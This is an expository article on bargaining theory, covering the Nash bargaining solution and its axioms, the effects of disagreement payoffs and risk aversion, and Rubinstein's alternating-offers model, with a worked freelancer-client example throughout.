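# Patience, Commitment Power and the Division of Surplus in Bargaining

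## What two bargainers divide, and why the split is hard to predict

Bargaining theory studies people who can gain by cooperating but disagree about the terms. It is part of economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A union and an employer bargain over wages, a couple over housework, and two governments over tariffs. Both sides prefer some agreement to none, but each prefers one that favours it. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) bases his definition on this combination of a common interest in cooperating and a conflict over how to do it.

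The subject has troubled economists since at least 1881, when Francis Edgeworth complained that nearly every kind of contract suffers from "indeterminateness". In a market with many buyers and sellers, a seller who asks too much loses the customer to a rival, and that competition fixes the price. Two parties who can deal only with each other have no such competition. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the first widely used formula for predicting a single outcome. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied tactics, and in 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed an open-ended exchange of offers and counter-offers. Usher (2008), in *Mysterious Bargaining*, argues that the models are still too far from real negotiation to justify conclusions about what terms people will agree on, or even whether they will agree.

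### A job worth 100 to two people

Suppose a freelancer would do a job for no less than 200, and a client would pay no more than 300. The 200 covers her time and trouble, so at that price she is no better off than without the job. The finished work is worth 300 to him. These two prices are their *reservation values*, the worst terms each would accept. The difference, 100, is the *surplus*, the total gain from the deal. A price of 230 gives her 30 of it and him 70, while a price of 290 gives her 90 and him 10. If they fail to agree, each gains nothing. These zero payoffs are the *disagreement point*, from which Nash measures each side's gain.

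Suppose both bargainers know both figures. Then neither can gain by lying about them, and they only have to settle who gets how much. Real bargainers often don't know both figures, and Muthoo traces many strikes and wars to that ignorance, since a long and damaging dispute can be the only convincing proof of what a side will accept.

The freelancer may hold a firm offer of 230 from another client. This is an *outside option*, which is what a party gets by leaving for good and dealing elsewhere. While the offer stands, she will turn down anything under 230. She may also earn 5 a day from a small maintenance contract that she would have to drop on starting the new job. Income a party receives while the dispute lasts is *impasse income*, also called an "inside option". In Muthoo's example of a marriage, each spouse's outside option is life after divorce, and the counterpart of impasse income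 is life in a continuing marriage with constant fights and no help around the house.

Waiting has a price too. If the freelancer regards 100 one round of talks later as equal to 90 today, her *discount factor*, written δ, is 0.9. Someone with a δ close to 1 hardly minds waiting, and someone with a δ close to 0 is desperate. Because the factor depends on how long a round lasts, economists also use a *discount rate*, r, which expresses the same impatience per unit of time. For a round of length Δ the two are linked by

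δ = e^(−rΔ).

At a discount rate r of 5% a week, the discount factor δ is about 0.951 per round if rounds are weekly and about 0.993 if they are daily, although the person is equally patient in both cases. For a given round length, more patience means a higher δ or, equivalently, a lower r.

A negotiator may also be bargaining for somebody else, the *principal*, who takes the gains and losses. A firm is the principal when it sends a purchasing manager or has software negotiate for it. Schelling noticed that a go-between can change the result. If a manager has authority to pay up to 250 and his directors will not meet again for months, he cannot agree to 251, however much the firm would like him to.

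### The size of the gain and its division

Schelling distinguishes two aspects of bargaining. The "efficiency" aspect is the search for arrangements that leave both sides better off, as when an insurer saves money and pleases a customer by paying cash instead of repairing the car. In the "distributional" aspect, more for one side means less for the other. His example is two dynamite trucks that meet on a road wide enough for only one.

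Both activities occur in the freelancer's case, and they affect each other. Suppose the client writes a clearer brief, which cuts the trouble of the job from 200 to 180. The surplus grows to 120. If the price stays at 250, she now gains 70 and he still gains 50, so she gets the whole benefit of his extra work. They would share the larger surplus equally only if he got the price down to 240. He may well foresee this and not write the clearer brief unless he expects to do well in the bargaining afterwards.

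An outcome is *efficient* if no other available outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Muthoo names two ways bargainers can fall short of efficiency, which are failing to agree and agreeing only after a costly delay. Suppose the freelancer and the client agree at once on a price of 202. She gains 2 and the client gains 98, so they realise the full surplus of 100 and the deal is efficient. It is also honest and voluntary, since nobody lied and she signed because 2 is better than nothing. Now suppose they agree on 250 one round late, when both have a δ of 0.9. Each gains 45 in today's terms, so 10 of the surplus is lost and the outcome is inefficient. The freelancer would still prefer it to the prompt deal at 202, because she gains 45 instead of 2.

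Whether the 202 is fair to her is a separate question. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, say that their kind of theory has little bearing on what a just agreement would be. They want to predict which agreement rational people will reach. Nash loosely calls the points that his two bargainers might accept "fair bargains", but he works out how much each could rationally expect to get.

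### Why no price stands out

Every price between 200 and 300 leaves both sides better off than no deal, which makes the final price hard to predict. Suppose the talks have reached 240. The client knows that the freelancer would take 230 rather than lose the job, and she knows that he would pay 250 rather than lose her. Either could therefore hold out for a better price, and the same is true at 210 or 290. As Schelling puts it, "There is no resting place." What she will settle for depends on what she expects him to accept, and that depends on what he expects of her. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, describes this as a feedback loop that leaves the problem open-ended.

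Nash made the difficulty precise in a 1953 paper with what economists now call the Nash demand game. The freelancer and the client each write down a share of the 100 without seeing what the other writes. If the two shares add up to 100 or less, each gets what they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing.

The standard tool for predicting play is the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies such that neither party could do better by changing only their own. Suppose she writes 70 and he writes 30. If she raises her demand to 71, the total exceeds the 100 available and she gets nothing. If she lowers it to 69, she gets 1 less. The same is true for him, so 70 and 30 form an equilibrium. The same argument applies to 50 and 50, to 2 and 98, and to every other pair that adds up to exactly 100. It is also an equilibrium for both to write 100, because both get nothing and neither can get more by changing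 only their own demand.

Modellers often pick the even split because it treats both sides alike and is the answer that each would expect the other to think of. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that this choice needs both of those added assumptions, because the game itself has a continuum of equilibria. Expectations can also support an uneven split. In a trade where everyone expected clients to keep 70, a freelancer who wrote 31 would get nothing, so the custom would persist even if nobody thought it fair.

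Rasmusen also lists equilibria in which the parties choose at random, and some of these waste much of the surplus. In one, each side randomizes between demanding 30 and demanding 70. A demand of 30 always succeeds, while a demand of 70 succeeds only if the other side asks for 30. The two demands therefore have the same expected payoff when the other side asks for 30 with probability 3/7 (70 × 3/7 = 30). Each side then demands 70 with probability 4/7, so both demand 70 and fail to reach a deal in 16 cases out of 49, about a third of the time. Each side averages 30, so on average 40 of the 100 goes to nobody. So even in the simplest version of the problem, the theory of rational choice does not guarantee that people who know they can gain from a deal will reach one.

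### Threats that nobody would carry out

Some equilibria look less believable because they depend on threats. Suppose the talks have two rounds, prices are whole numbers, and δ is 0.9 for both sides. In the first round, the freelancer names a price and the client accepts or refuses it. If he refuses, he names a price in the second round, and if she refuses that, the job is off. Before they start, she announces that unless he agrees to pay 290 in the first round, she will refuse whatever he offers in the second.

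If the client believes her, he pays, since paying gains him 10 and refusing gains him nothing. If he will pay at most 290, she can do no better than ask for 290. The two plans are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

If he says no anyway, he can offer 201 in the second round. She will accept, because accepting gains her 1 and keeping her word gains her nothing. He can therefore count on gaining 99 in the second round, which is worth 89.1 to him today, so he should refuse any first-round price that leaves him less than that. The most she can get is 210, which leaves him 90. Once he sees that she won't carry out her threat, her share falls from 90 to 10.

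A pair of strategies that passes this test is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, an idea that Binmore and colleagues take from the economist Reinhard Selten. Neither player can gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points that the strategies would never lead to. A plan to refuse 201 fails because, once offered 201, she would rather take it. The client does so well here because the rules let him make the last offer. Rubinstein's game has no last offer, since the offers can go on for ever.

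Selten's idea does not help with the demand game, because both sides move at once and neither can back down later. To get a single prediction, theorists have to specify who may offer what, and when. Usher's doubts apply to this step. Binmore and colleagues partly agree, accepting that people seldom follow procedures as definite as the ones they model. But they argue that a good model keeps the essential strengths of each side's position even if it simplifies the haggling.

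The split would become hard to predict again if bargainers could bind themselves to their demands. If the freelancer could commit to holding out for 90, the client could do no better than to demand the remaining 10. The same is true of any other figure, so every split would again be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues doubt that bargainers can often bind themselves like that. Muthoo takes a middle position, that people can make it costly but not impossible to retreat from a demand. How reliable the theory's predictions are depends a good deal on who is right.

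### What "bargaining power" leaves out

Terms like "bargaining power" do not explain how two bargainers split a surplus if they mean only that the stronger side gets more. Schelling objects that, used this way, they amount to saying that "negotiations are won by those who win". Binmore and colleagues describe how economists, lacking a better explanation, relied for years on a vague notion of "bargaining ability".

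A common generalisation of Nash's formula gives the freelancer a weight β between 0 and 1 and the client a weight of 1 − β, and picks the gain x for her that maximises x^β × (100 − x)^(1−β). Vartiainen shows that she then gets the fraction β of the surplus. So a price of 270 implies that her bargaining power β is 0.7, and a price of 202 implies that it is 0.02. No price could contradict the formula, because β is simply her share of the surplus. β helps explain the split only when it is derived from something an observer could measure before the talks begin, such as the two sides' discount rates.

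The literature relies mainly on four quantities of that sort. The first is patience. Muthoo notes that a union with a large strike fund, or a firm with a full warehouse, can sit out a dispute more easily and should get more. He gives the example of Margaret Thatcher's government, which had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before confronting the miners' union. The second is the bargainers' alternatives, both outside options and impasse income. The third is tolerance of risk. If there is a chance each day that the client's project will be cancelled and the job lost, the side that fears this more will concede more to close the deal early. The fourth is commitment. Suppose the freelancer has promised her existing customers a refund if she ever works for less than 280, and the refunds would cost her more than 80. Then no price below 280 leaves her better off, and she can say so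 truthfully.

These sources of bargaining power can pull in opposite directions, which is the best reason to distinguish them. Muthoo argues that poverty weakens a bargainer because poor people and poor countries are in more of a hurry to settle. Schelling denies that money, strength or intelligence is a general advantage, and observes that a government too weak to control its own finances may receive aid that a more capable one would not. Muthoo's argument is about patience, while Schelling's is about commitment. Wealth lets the client wait, but it also makes it harder for him to convince anyone that he cannot go above 250. An observer who knows that he is rich, but not whether the outcome will depend on delay or on who can refuse to move, cannot tell whether to expect a price nearer 200 or nearer 300.

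## Nash's solution and the effect of disagreement payoffs and risk

Nash avoided this difficulty by not modelling the haggling. He listed four conditions, or *axioms*, that he thought an agreement between two rational people should satisfy, and proved that only one rule satisfies all four in every bargaining problem. This rule, the *Nash bargaining solution*, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If the freelancer gains x, the client gains 100 − x. The product x(100 − x) is 2,100 at a 30/70 split, 2,400 at 40/60, and reaches its maximum of 2,500 at an even split, where the price is 250.

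An even split is the obvious proposal when the two sides are alike, so Nash's solution is more useful when they differ in what they would have without a deal or in how they feel about risk. Nash assumed that both sides are highly rational and equally good at bargaining, and that each knows the other's preferences, so the theory does not cover bluffing.

### Gains in utility

Nash measured gains in *utility*, a number for how much a person wants an outcome. The numbers come from choices between gambles. Suppose someone would be as happy to get a Buick for certain as to toss a coin for a Cadillac or nothing. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and the Cadillac 10, the Buick has a utility of 5. The scale is arbitrary, so 0, 50 and 100 would describe the same preferences as 0, 5 and 10. Nash set the utility of disagreement to 0 and did not fix the unit.

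In Nash's main example, Bill and Jack have no money and can only swap belongings. Each item has a separate value to each of them. Jack's pen, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. The product of their gains is largest when Bill hands over everything except a box and Jack hands over everything except a hat. Bill then gives up things worth 8 to him for things worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept his ball as well, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would fall to 56. The gains of 12 and 5 do not show that Bill did better than Jack, because they are in different units.

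### The axioms and the proof

In plain words, the four axioms are these:

- Efficiency: the bargainers do not settle on a deal if another deal would make both of them better off.
- Symmetry: if the gains open to one side are the mirror image of the gains open to the other, both gain equally. Nash uses this axiom to express equal bargaining skill.
- Scale invariance: changing the units of one person's utility does not change the deal.
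- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the bargainers would choose a certain deal, and some of the deals they would not have chosen disappear, they still choose it.

Nash also lets the bargainers agree on a lottery between deals, which the proof needs.

Bill and Jack's swap shows how the proof works. If we measure Bill's gains in units of 12 and Jack's in units of 5, the swap with the largest product gives each of them a gain of 1. By scale invariance, changing the units does not affect the solution. No other deal can give them gains that add up to more than 2. If a deal gave Bill 1 + a and Jack 1 + b, with a + b above zero, they could agree on a lottery that gives them this deal with a small probability ε and the swap otherwise. Their expected gains would be 1 + εa and 1 + εb, and the product would be 1 + ε(a + b) + ε²ab. For a small enough ε this is more than 1, which contradicts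 the assumption that the swap has the largest product.

Next, imagine a wider problem in which Bill and Jack could have any pair of gains adding up to 2 or less. Their positions in it are identical, so by symmetry and efficiency they would each gain 1. The real problem allows only some of these deals, but they include the one that gives each of them 1. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, they choose that deal in the real problem too.

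### How well the axioms hold up

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, writes that a rule like Nash's can be used to predict what bargainers will do, as Nash intended, or to recommend a settlement, as an arbitrator would. An axiom may suit one use better than the other.

Efficiency is a natural requirement for an arbitrator's settlement, but it is more doubtful as a prediction because it rules out strikes and failed talks by assumption. Binmore and colleagues show that under some procedures, even fully informed bargainers who lose very little from delay can waste time in equilibrium. Symmetry is reasonable if the analyst knows of no difference between the two sides except their payoffs, but less so when, for example, an experienced purchasing manager faces a novice.

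Scale invariance treats a proportional increase in one person's gains as if it were only a change of units. In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2002) give the example of two people dividing 50 poker chips worth a cent each. By symmetry, each takes 25. If each chip instead pays the second person two cents, and both people value money in proportion to its amount, his gains double, which is mathematically the same as changing the units. He therefore still gets 25 chips, now worth 50 cents, while the other person gets 25 cents. Anyone who thinks he should give up a few chips is comparing the two people's gains, which the axiom does not allow.

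The most contested axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash argued that if two people would agree on a deal with every option available, they should be willing to agree not to pursue the other options. Vartiainen compares this to consistency in a single person's choices and thinks the axiom fits an arbitrator best. When two people bargain, an option that neither expects to end up with may still affect what each can credibly ask for.

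Suppose the client's firm forbids any price above 260. The freelancer can then gain at most 60, while the client can gain as much as 100. Under Nash's solution the price stays at 250, because that deal is still available. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms, under which each side's gain is proportional to the most it could gain, here 60 to 100. She gets 37.5 and he gets 62.5, so the price falls to 237.50. This seems closer to what would happen if she usually opens high and works down, since the cap leaves her less room to concede.

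Kalai and Smorodinsky keep efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but replace Nash's independence axiom. They assume that if new deals appear and the most each side could hope for stays the same, neither side should end up worse off. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose two firms, both indifferent to risk, earn nothing without a deal and can choose a project that earns them 100 and 0, one that earns them 0 and 100, or one that earns them 75 each. Nash's solution is 75 each. If a new project would earn the first firm 100 and the second 70, Nash's solution switches to it, because the product of the firms' earnings rises from 5,625 to 7,000. The second firm then earns 5 less because the new project became available. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the firms would hold a weighted lottery between the new project and the one that pays only the second firm, and each would expect about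 76.9.

Rejecting the independence axiom does not by itself refute Nash's solution. Vartiainen describes a later proof, for groups of any size, that replaces the axiom with the assumption that when some members leave with their shares, the rest have no reason to redivide what remains. When two risk-neutral people divide a fixed sum with no cap on either share, the two rules both give an even split.

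### What each side has without a deal

Suppose the freelancer's agency will pay her 10 if the talks fail. Her lowest acceptable price rises to 210. The rule now maximises (x − 10)(100 − x), which peaks at x = 55, a price of 255. She gets the 10 she would have had anyway plus half of the remaining 90. Raising her payoff from failed talks by 10 therefore raises her payoff from a deal by only 5.

If her disagreement payoff is d₁ and the client's is d₂, her share of the original 100 is

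x = 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

The split depends only on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. If both would receive 10 when the talks fail, they again split the surplus evenly. Lowering the client's payoff by 10 helps her as much as raising hers by 10. If the client had to pay her the 10 as a cancellation fee, the payoffs would be 10 and −10, and she would get 60. A bargainer therefore has a reason to make failure worse for the other side, and Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to such threats. Whether a real payoff, such as the other client's offer of 230, belongs in the formula depends on what would happen if the talks stalled or collapsed.

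### How fear of risk changes the split

So far both sides have valued money in proportion to its amount. Suppose instead that the client values a gain of y at √y. An even chance of gaining 100 or nothing is then worth half of √100, or 5, to him. A certain gain of 25 is also worth 5, so he would accept a sure 25 in place of a gamble that pays 50 on average. He is therefore *risk-averse*. The freelancer still values money in proportion to its amount.

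Nash's rule now maximises x√(100 − x), which peaks at x = 66.7, so she gets 66.7 and he gets 33.3, at a price of about 267. Kıbrıs finds the same two-to-one division in tariff negotiations between the European Union, whose utility is linear in the tariff cut, and a candidate country, whose utility is the square root of its tariff. When both sides have square-root utility, the split is even again.

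We can see why by comparing the risk of losing the deal that each would accept to gain 1 more. At an even split, the freelancer would accept a risk of about 2%, since a 98% chance of 51 is worth about 50 to her. The client would accept only about 1%. She can therefore push harder than the client until she has 66.7, where both would accept a risk of about 1.5%.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, in general, if a more risk-averse person takes a bargainer's place, the opponent gets more. This also holds for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which would give this client 38.2.

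The effect can be very small, depending on how much money the client already has. Taking the square root of the gain alone assumes he has no other money. If he has 1,000 in savings and values his total wealth by its square root, he is barely averse to risking the deal, and he gets 49.7 of the 100. By this reasoning, risk aversion matters most to people bargaining over a large part of what they own.

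It is also unclear whether the result is about risk. Volij and Winter point out that the predicted outcome is a fixed sum, with no gamble. Alvin Roth, one of the three who proved the result, attributed it to "strategic risk", meaning each side's fear that the other will not agree, but Nash's model contains no such uncertainty. The square root also means that the client values his second 50 less than his first, whether or not he fears gambling. Volij and Winter redo the analysis using the economist Menahem Yaari's theory, which separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to wealth. In that version, making risk-averse bargainers more risk-averse does not change Nash's split.

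*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that, even within the standard theory, the caution that matters is aversion to gambles that could end in breakdown or a bad deal. Suppose a second client is indifferent to risk while his gain is below 40, but far more cautious than the first client about any gamble between larger gains. At a gain of 33.3, he would accept a nearly 3% risk of breakdown to gain 1 more, about twice the risk the freelancer would accept, so he holds out for at least 40. Yet most people who watched both clients choose between investments would call him the more cautious one. Rausser and Simon prove that such reversals remain possible however small the range of bad outcomes in which the second person is bolder.

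### When the deal itself is risky

In Nash's solution, a more risk-averse player gets worse terms when the bargaining is over riskless outcomes, such as a fixed sum of money. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that this can reverse if a deal might leave a player worse off than disagreement. The more risk-averse player must then get better terms to compensate for the risk.

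Suppose the freelancer's work will turn out to be worth either 600 or nothing to the client, with equal odds, and the contract must name one price. The average is still 300, so a client indifferent to risk would pay 250 under Nash's rule. A client with savings of 400 who values total wealth by its square root would pay at most 243.75, so he would refuse that price. Nash's rule gives a price of about 222 for him. If the work were certain to be worth 300, this client would pay 250.70, slightly more than the risk-neutral client.

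The client's caution gets him a lower price but doesn't make the deal better for him overall. He still faces an even chance of losing 222, and he values the deal about as much as a certain gain of 25. The freelancer gains only 22 instead of 50, because the client's fear of risk reduces the surplus they share and she bears part of the loss.

Models that describe the bargaining step by step have produced other exceptions. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, studies a contest in which neither side knows the other's preferences and each waits for the other to give in. In this contest, an increase in one player's risk aversion can hurt the opponent, and a player may want to seem more risk-averse than he is. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* reports that risk aversion can raise a bargainer's payoff even when both sides have full information.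 So the 66.7 to 33.3 split is a safe prediction only for a riskless deal between people whose risk aversion takes the form the formula assumes.

### Weights and what they explain

Without the symmetry axiom, the other three axioms narrow the possible rules only to the family of weighted solutions introduced earlier, which maximise x^β × (100 − x)^(1−β).

The weight can help predict outcomes if it stays the same from one negotiation to the next. Suppose the freelancer usually gets 70 of every 100, so β is 0.7. Her agency now promises her 10 if the negotiation fails. She should then get 10 plus 70% of the remaining 90, which is 73. That is a rise of 3, whereas equal weights predict a rise of 5, so an observer could check which occurs.

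A single split cannot show where the weight comes from, though. A weight inferred from it is a residual, which includes the effect of everything the model left out. Suppose an observer knows only that the price was 267. Perhaps both sides were indifferent to risk and the freelancer had a β of 2/3. Or perhaps they had equal weights and the client valued money by its square root. Both explanations predict the same price, because x^(2/3) × (100 − x)^(1/3) is x√(100 − x) raised to the power 2/3, so the two expressions peak at the same x.

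Binmore and colleagues credit Nash with rejecting the view, held even by von Neumann and Morgenstern, that the bargaining outcome depends on psychological traits outside the model. Fitting the bargaining weight β to the observed price brings those traits back as a parameter.

### Time, offers and moves

Nash's rule uses only the possible gains and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs notes that it therefore treats two negotiations with the same payoffs as the same problem, even if they differ greatly in practice, and that critics have objected to this. In the two-round talks described earlier, the client made the last offer, and the freelancer could get no more than 210. Under Nash's rule, the price is 250 whoever makes the last offer.

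Some procedures lead to Nash's solution. In final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses to settle salary disputes, the arbitrator must choose one of the two sides' offers. Yildiz, in *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, considers an arbitrator who picks the offer with the larger Nash product. He would choose an offer that gives the freelancer 45 over one that gives her 60, since 45 × 55 is larger than 60 × 40. If both sides submit their offers at the same time, each does best by proposing Nash's solution. If they submit them in turn and both lose from delay, the side that goes first gets a little more than half.

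Nash's formula does not account for delay, so a deal reached after a year of talks counts the same as one reached on the first morning. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, present the models of the 1980s that include time explicitly. Binmore and colleagues justify including it by citing the economist John Cross, who remarked in 1969 that people who did not care when they agreed would not care whether they agreed at all.

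## Patience in Rubinstein's model of alternating offers

If people do care when they agree, each refusal hurts them by delaying agreement, and the side that minds waiting less can hold out for more. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, turned this idea into an exact prediction. In his model, two players take turns proposing how to divide the surplus. The other player either accepts, which ends the talks, or refuses and makes the next proposal one round later. This delay is the only penalty for refusing. Earlier offers bind neither player, and the talks have no deadline.

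### Three rounds

Bargaining with a deadline is easier to solve, and the economist Ingolf Ståhl had studied it before Rubinstein. Suppose the freelancer and the client have three rounds in which to divide their 100. She proposes in rounds one and three, he proposes in round two, and if they still disagree after that, the job is cancelled. Her discount factor is 0.6 and his is 0.4, so both are very impatient, but he is more impatient than she is.

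We solve the game by *backward induction*, starting with the last round and working back. In round three she can ask for the whole 100, because he gets nothing by refusing. A gain of 100 one round later is worth 60 to her, so in round two he has to offer her 60 and can keep 40. That 40 one round later is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to him, so in round one she should offer him 16 and keep 84. The price is 284, and he accepts it at once, provided both reason back from the end, which not everyone does in laboratory tests.

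Part of her 84 comes from having the last word. If the talks had only two rounds, he would make the last offer, and she would have to give him 40 in round one. The more rounds there are, the less the last offer matters:

| Rounds | Who makes the last offer | Freelancer's share of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | client | 60.0 |
| 3 | freelancer | 84.0 |
| 4 | client | 74.4 |
| 5 | freelancer | 80.2 |
| 6 | client | 77.9 |
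| 7 | freelancer | 79.2 |

The shares close in on about 78.9 from both sides. Rubinstein's game, which has no last round, gives her exactly this limit.

### No last round

Without a last round, backward induction has no starting point. Nash equilibrium doesn't narrow the outcome either, since Ray (2006) shows in *Binding Agreements I* that it allows any division. As in the two-round talks, many of these equilibria depend on empty threats. For example, if both sides plan to refuse anything under 50, he would still take 40 now, because 50 a round later is worth only 20 to him.

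In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a proposer offers the other side just as much as refusing is worth to it. Let x be the fraction of the surplus that the freelancer keeps when she proposes, and y the fraction the client keeps when he proposes. Then

1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x,

where δ₁ is her discount factor and δ₂ is his. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) and y = (1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

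With discount factors of 0.6 for her and 0.4 for him, x is 0.789 and y is 0.526. She asks for 78.9 of the 100 and leaves him 21.1. If he refuses, he can get 52.6 in the next round, but that is worth only 21.1 to him now, so he has no reason to refuse.

In this equilibrium each side always makes the same proposal, whatever has happened before. Binmore and colleagues argue against considering only such strategies, because they imply odd beliefs. If the freelancer's strategy were to offer an even split but she had asked for 60 every time so far, the client would still have to expect an even split next time. So it matters whether bargainers who react to each other's past behaviour could reach a different division.

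### Why there is only one outcome

Rasmusen (2001) explains in notes on Rubinstein's paper that its proof is difficult because it covers every kind of bargaining cost that meets a list of general assumptions. Shaked and Sutton (1984) give a much shorter proof in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, which studies a firm that bargains with its workers but can, with some difficulty, replace them with outsiders.

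Let M₁ be the most the freelancer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when she proposes first, and m₁ the least. Let M₂ and m₂ be the corresponding amounts for the client when he proposes first.

Suppose it is her turn to propose. If he refuses, he becomes the proposer and can get at most M₂, which is worth δ₂M₂ to him now. He will therefore accept anything above that, and she can be sure of keeping the rest:

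m₁ ≥ 1 − δ₂M₂.

Now suppose it is his turn. If she refuses, she will get at least m₁ a round later, so she accepts nothing below δ₁m₁, and a deal now leaves him at most 1 − δ₁m₁. He cannot do better by making an offer that she will refuse, because she then gets at least m₁ in the next round and he has to wait for what is left. So

M₂ ≤ 1 − δ₁m₁.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives m₁ ≥ 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁m₁), so m₁ ≥ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). The same two steps with the roles exchanged give M₁ ≤ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). Since m₁ is the least she can get and M₁ is the most, she gets exactly (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

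The client can never get more than 100 when he proposes, so refusing is worth at most 40 to him, and she can be sure of 60 when she proposes. Refusing is then worth at least 36 to her, so he can never get more than 64, and she can be sure of 74.4. Two more steps raise her guaranteed share to 77.9. If we start instead from the fact that she can never get more than 100, the same reasoning shows that she can get at most 84, then at most 80.2, then at most 79.2. These bounds are the shares in the table above, so the argument for talks with no deadline repeats the calculation for talks with one.

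It also follows that they agree at once. She gets 78.9, and he gets at least 21.1 because he can refuse her first offer, propose in the next round and keep 52.6, which is worth 21.1 to him in the first round. These amounts add up to 100. If they delayed, the gains would be worth less than 100 in total, so at least one of them would get less than the proof guarantees.

### A delay that never happens

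The client accepts 21.1 because refusing would be worth the same to him, so the price depends on what each side would lose by waiting, even though nobody waits. If he becomes more patient and his discount factor rises from 0.4 to 0.9, her share falls from 78.9 to 21.7. They sign in the first round in both cases, so an observer would never see him wait. Similarly, a union's strike fund can raise wages even in a year without strikes.

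Shaked and Sutton offer another way to see this when both sides are equally patient. Mao (2015), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures*, restates and extends it. Suppose both discount factors are 0.8, so that the surplus shrinks from 100 to 80, 64, 51.2 and so on. If the client refused her offer in round one, 20 would be lost. If she refused his in round two, another 16 would be lost, then 12.8 if he refused her next offer, and so on. Her share is the sum of the losses from refusals of her offers, 20 + 12.8 + 8.2 + …, which comes to 55.6. His is 16 + 10.2 + …, or 44.4.

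Being more patient never hurts a player in this model. Binmore and colleagues report that this is true for time preferences in general, not only for people who discount at a constant rate.

### Short rounds

In that last example, the two people are equally patient, but she gets more of the surplus because she makes the first offer. The proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the other side δ/(1 + δ). This first-mover advantage depends on how much the two sides lose from a single round of delay. If a refusal delayed agreement by only the few minutes it takes to name another figure, making the first offer should hardly matter.

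To see what remains, write each discount factor as e^(−rΔ), where Δ is again the length of a round. The first proposer's share becomes

x = (1 − e^(−r₂Δ))/(1 − e^(−(r₁ + r₂)Δ)).

For a very small number z, 1 − e^(−z) is almost equal to z. As the rounds get shorter, the top of the fraction approaches r₂Δ and the bottom (r₁ + r₂)Δ. The Δ cancels, and

x → r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

Suppose the freelancer's discount rate is 5% a year and the client's is 20%. As the time between offers shrinks, her share approaches 20/25, or 80%. The table shows how quickly it converges.

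| Length of a round | Her share if she proposes first | Her share if he proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 81.9 | 78.0 |
| One month | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| One day | 80.01 | 79.99 |

The gains are inversely proportional to the discount rates, with a ratio of four to one here. The bargaining weight β is therefore r₂/(r₁ + r₂), so an observer can calculate it from the discount rates instead of inferring it from the price. This result also connects the model to Nash's rule, as Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*.

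### Quick replies

So far both sides have needed the same time to come back with a counter-offer. Suppose instead that the freelancer needs a time Δ₁ to make a new proposal after she has refused one, and the client needs Δ₂. A refusal by him now delays the deal by Δ₂, and a refusal by her delays it by Δ₁. The two equations become

1 − x = e^(−r₂Δ₂) × y and 1 − y = e^(−r₁Δ₁) × x,

and her share is

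x = (1 − e^(−r₂Δ₂))/(1 − e^(−(r₁Δ₁ + r₂Δ₂))).

If both reply times shrink while the ratio between them stays the same, this tends to

x → r₂Δ₂/(r₁Δ₁ + r₂Δ₂).

Each side's discount rate appears only multiplied by that side's reply time, so halving her reply time helps her exactly as much as halving her discount rate. If both discount at 5% a year, but she answers within an hour while he needs four hours to consult his office, she gets 80, just as she did when he was four times as impatient. If he discounts at 5% and she at 20%, but she is still four times as quick, the two advantages cancel and they split the surplus evenly.

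His slowness doesn't hurt her, even though she would have to wait the four hours too. They would wait only if he refused her offer, and he decides whether to refuse by how much he himself minds waiting. She needs to offer him only enough to make up for the delay he would impose on himself, so being slow weakens his position even if she minds the delay more than he does.

Under the formula, someone who replies in a minute to an equally patient opponent who needs a day would get 99.9 of the 100, which is why it matters how fast AI systems can reply. But the formula assumes that neither bargainer can change the reply times. If the client could say "I'll give you an answer now" whenever it suited him, he would no longer be the slow side.

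### Costs that do not depend on the gain

With discounting, a person's loss from delay is proportional to what they stand to gain. Other bargaining costs, such as a hotel bill or a lawyer's daily fee, are the same whatever the outcome. Rubinstein also solved the case in which each side loses a fixed amount per round. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other side, the first proposer takes the entire surplus.

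Suppose the freelancer and the client are dividing 100, and each round of talks costs her 1 and him 2. Say she would get z in some later round when it is her turn to propose. One round earlier, he has to offer her z − 1, and he keeps 101 − z. One round before that, she has to offer him 2 less than he would keep, or 99 − z, and she keeps z + 1. Her share therefore rises by 1 each time we go back two rounds. Since the talks have no end, we can always start from a round late enough for her share to reach 100 by the time we get back to the first. If she proposes first, she keeps all 100. He accepts 0 because refusing would get him only 1 in the next round and cost him 2. If he proposes first, he gets 1, which is what it would cost her to wait one round.

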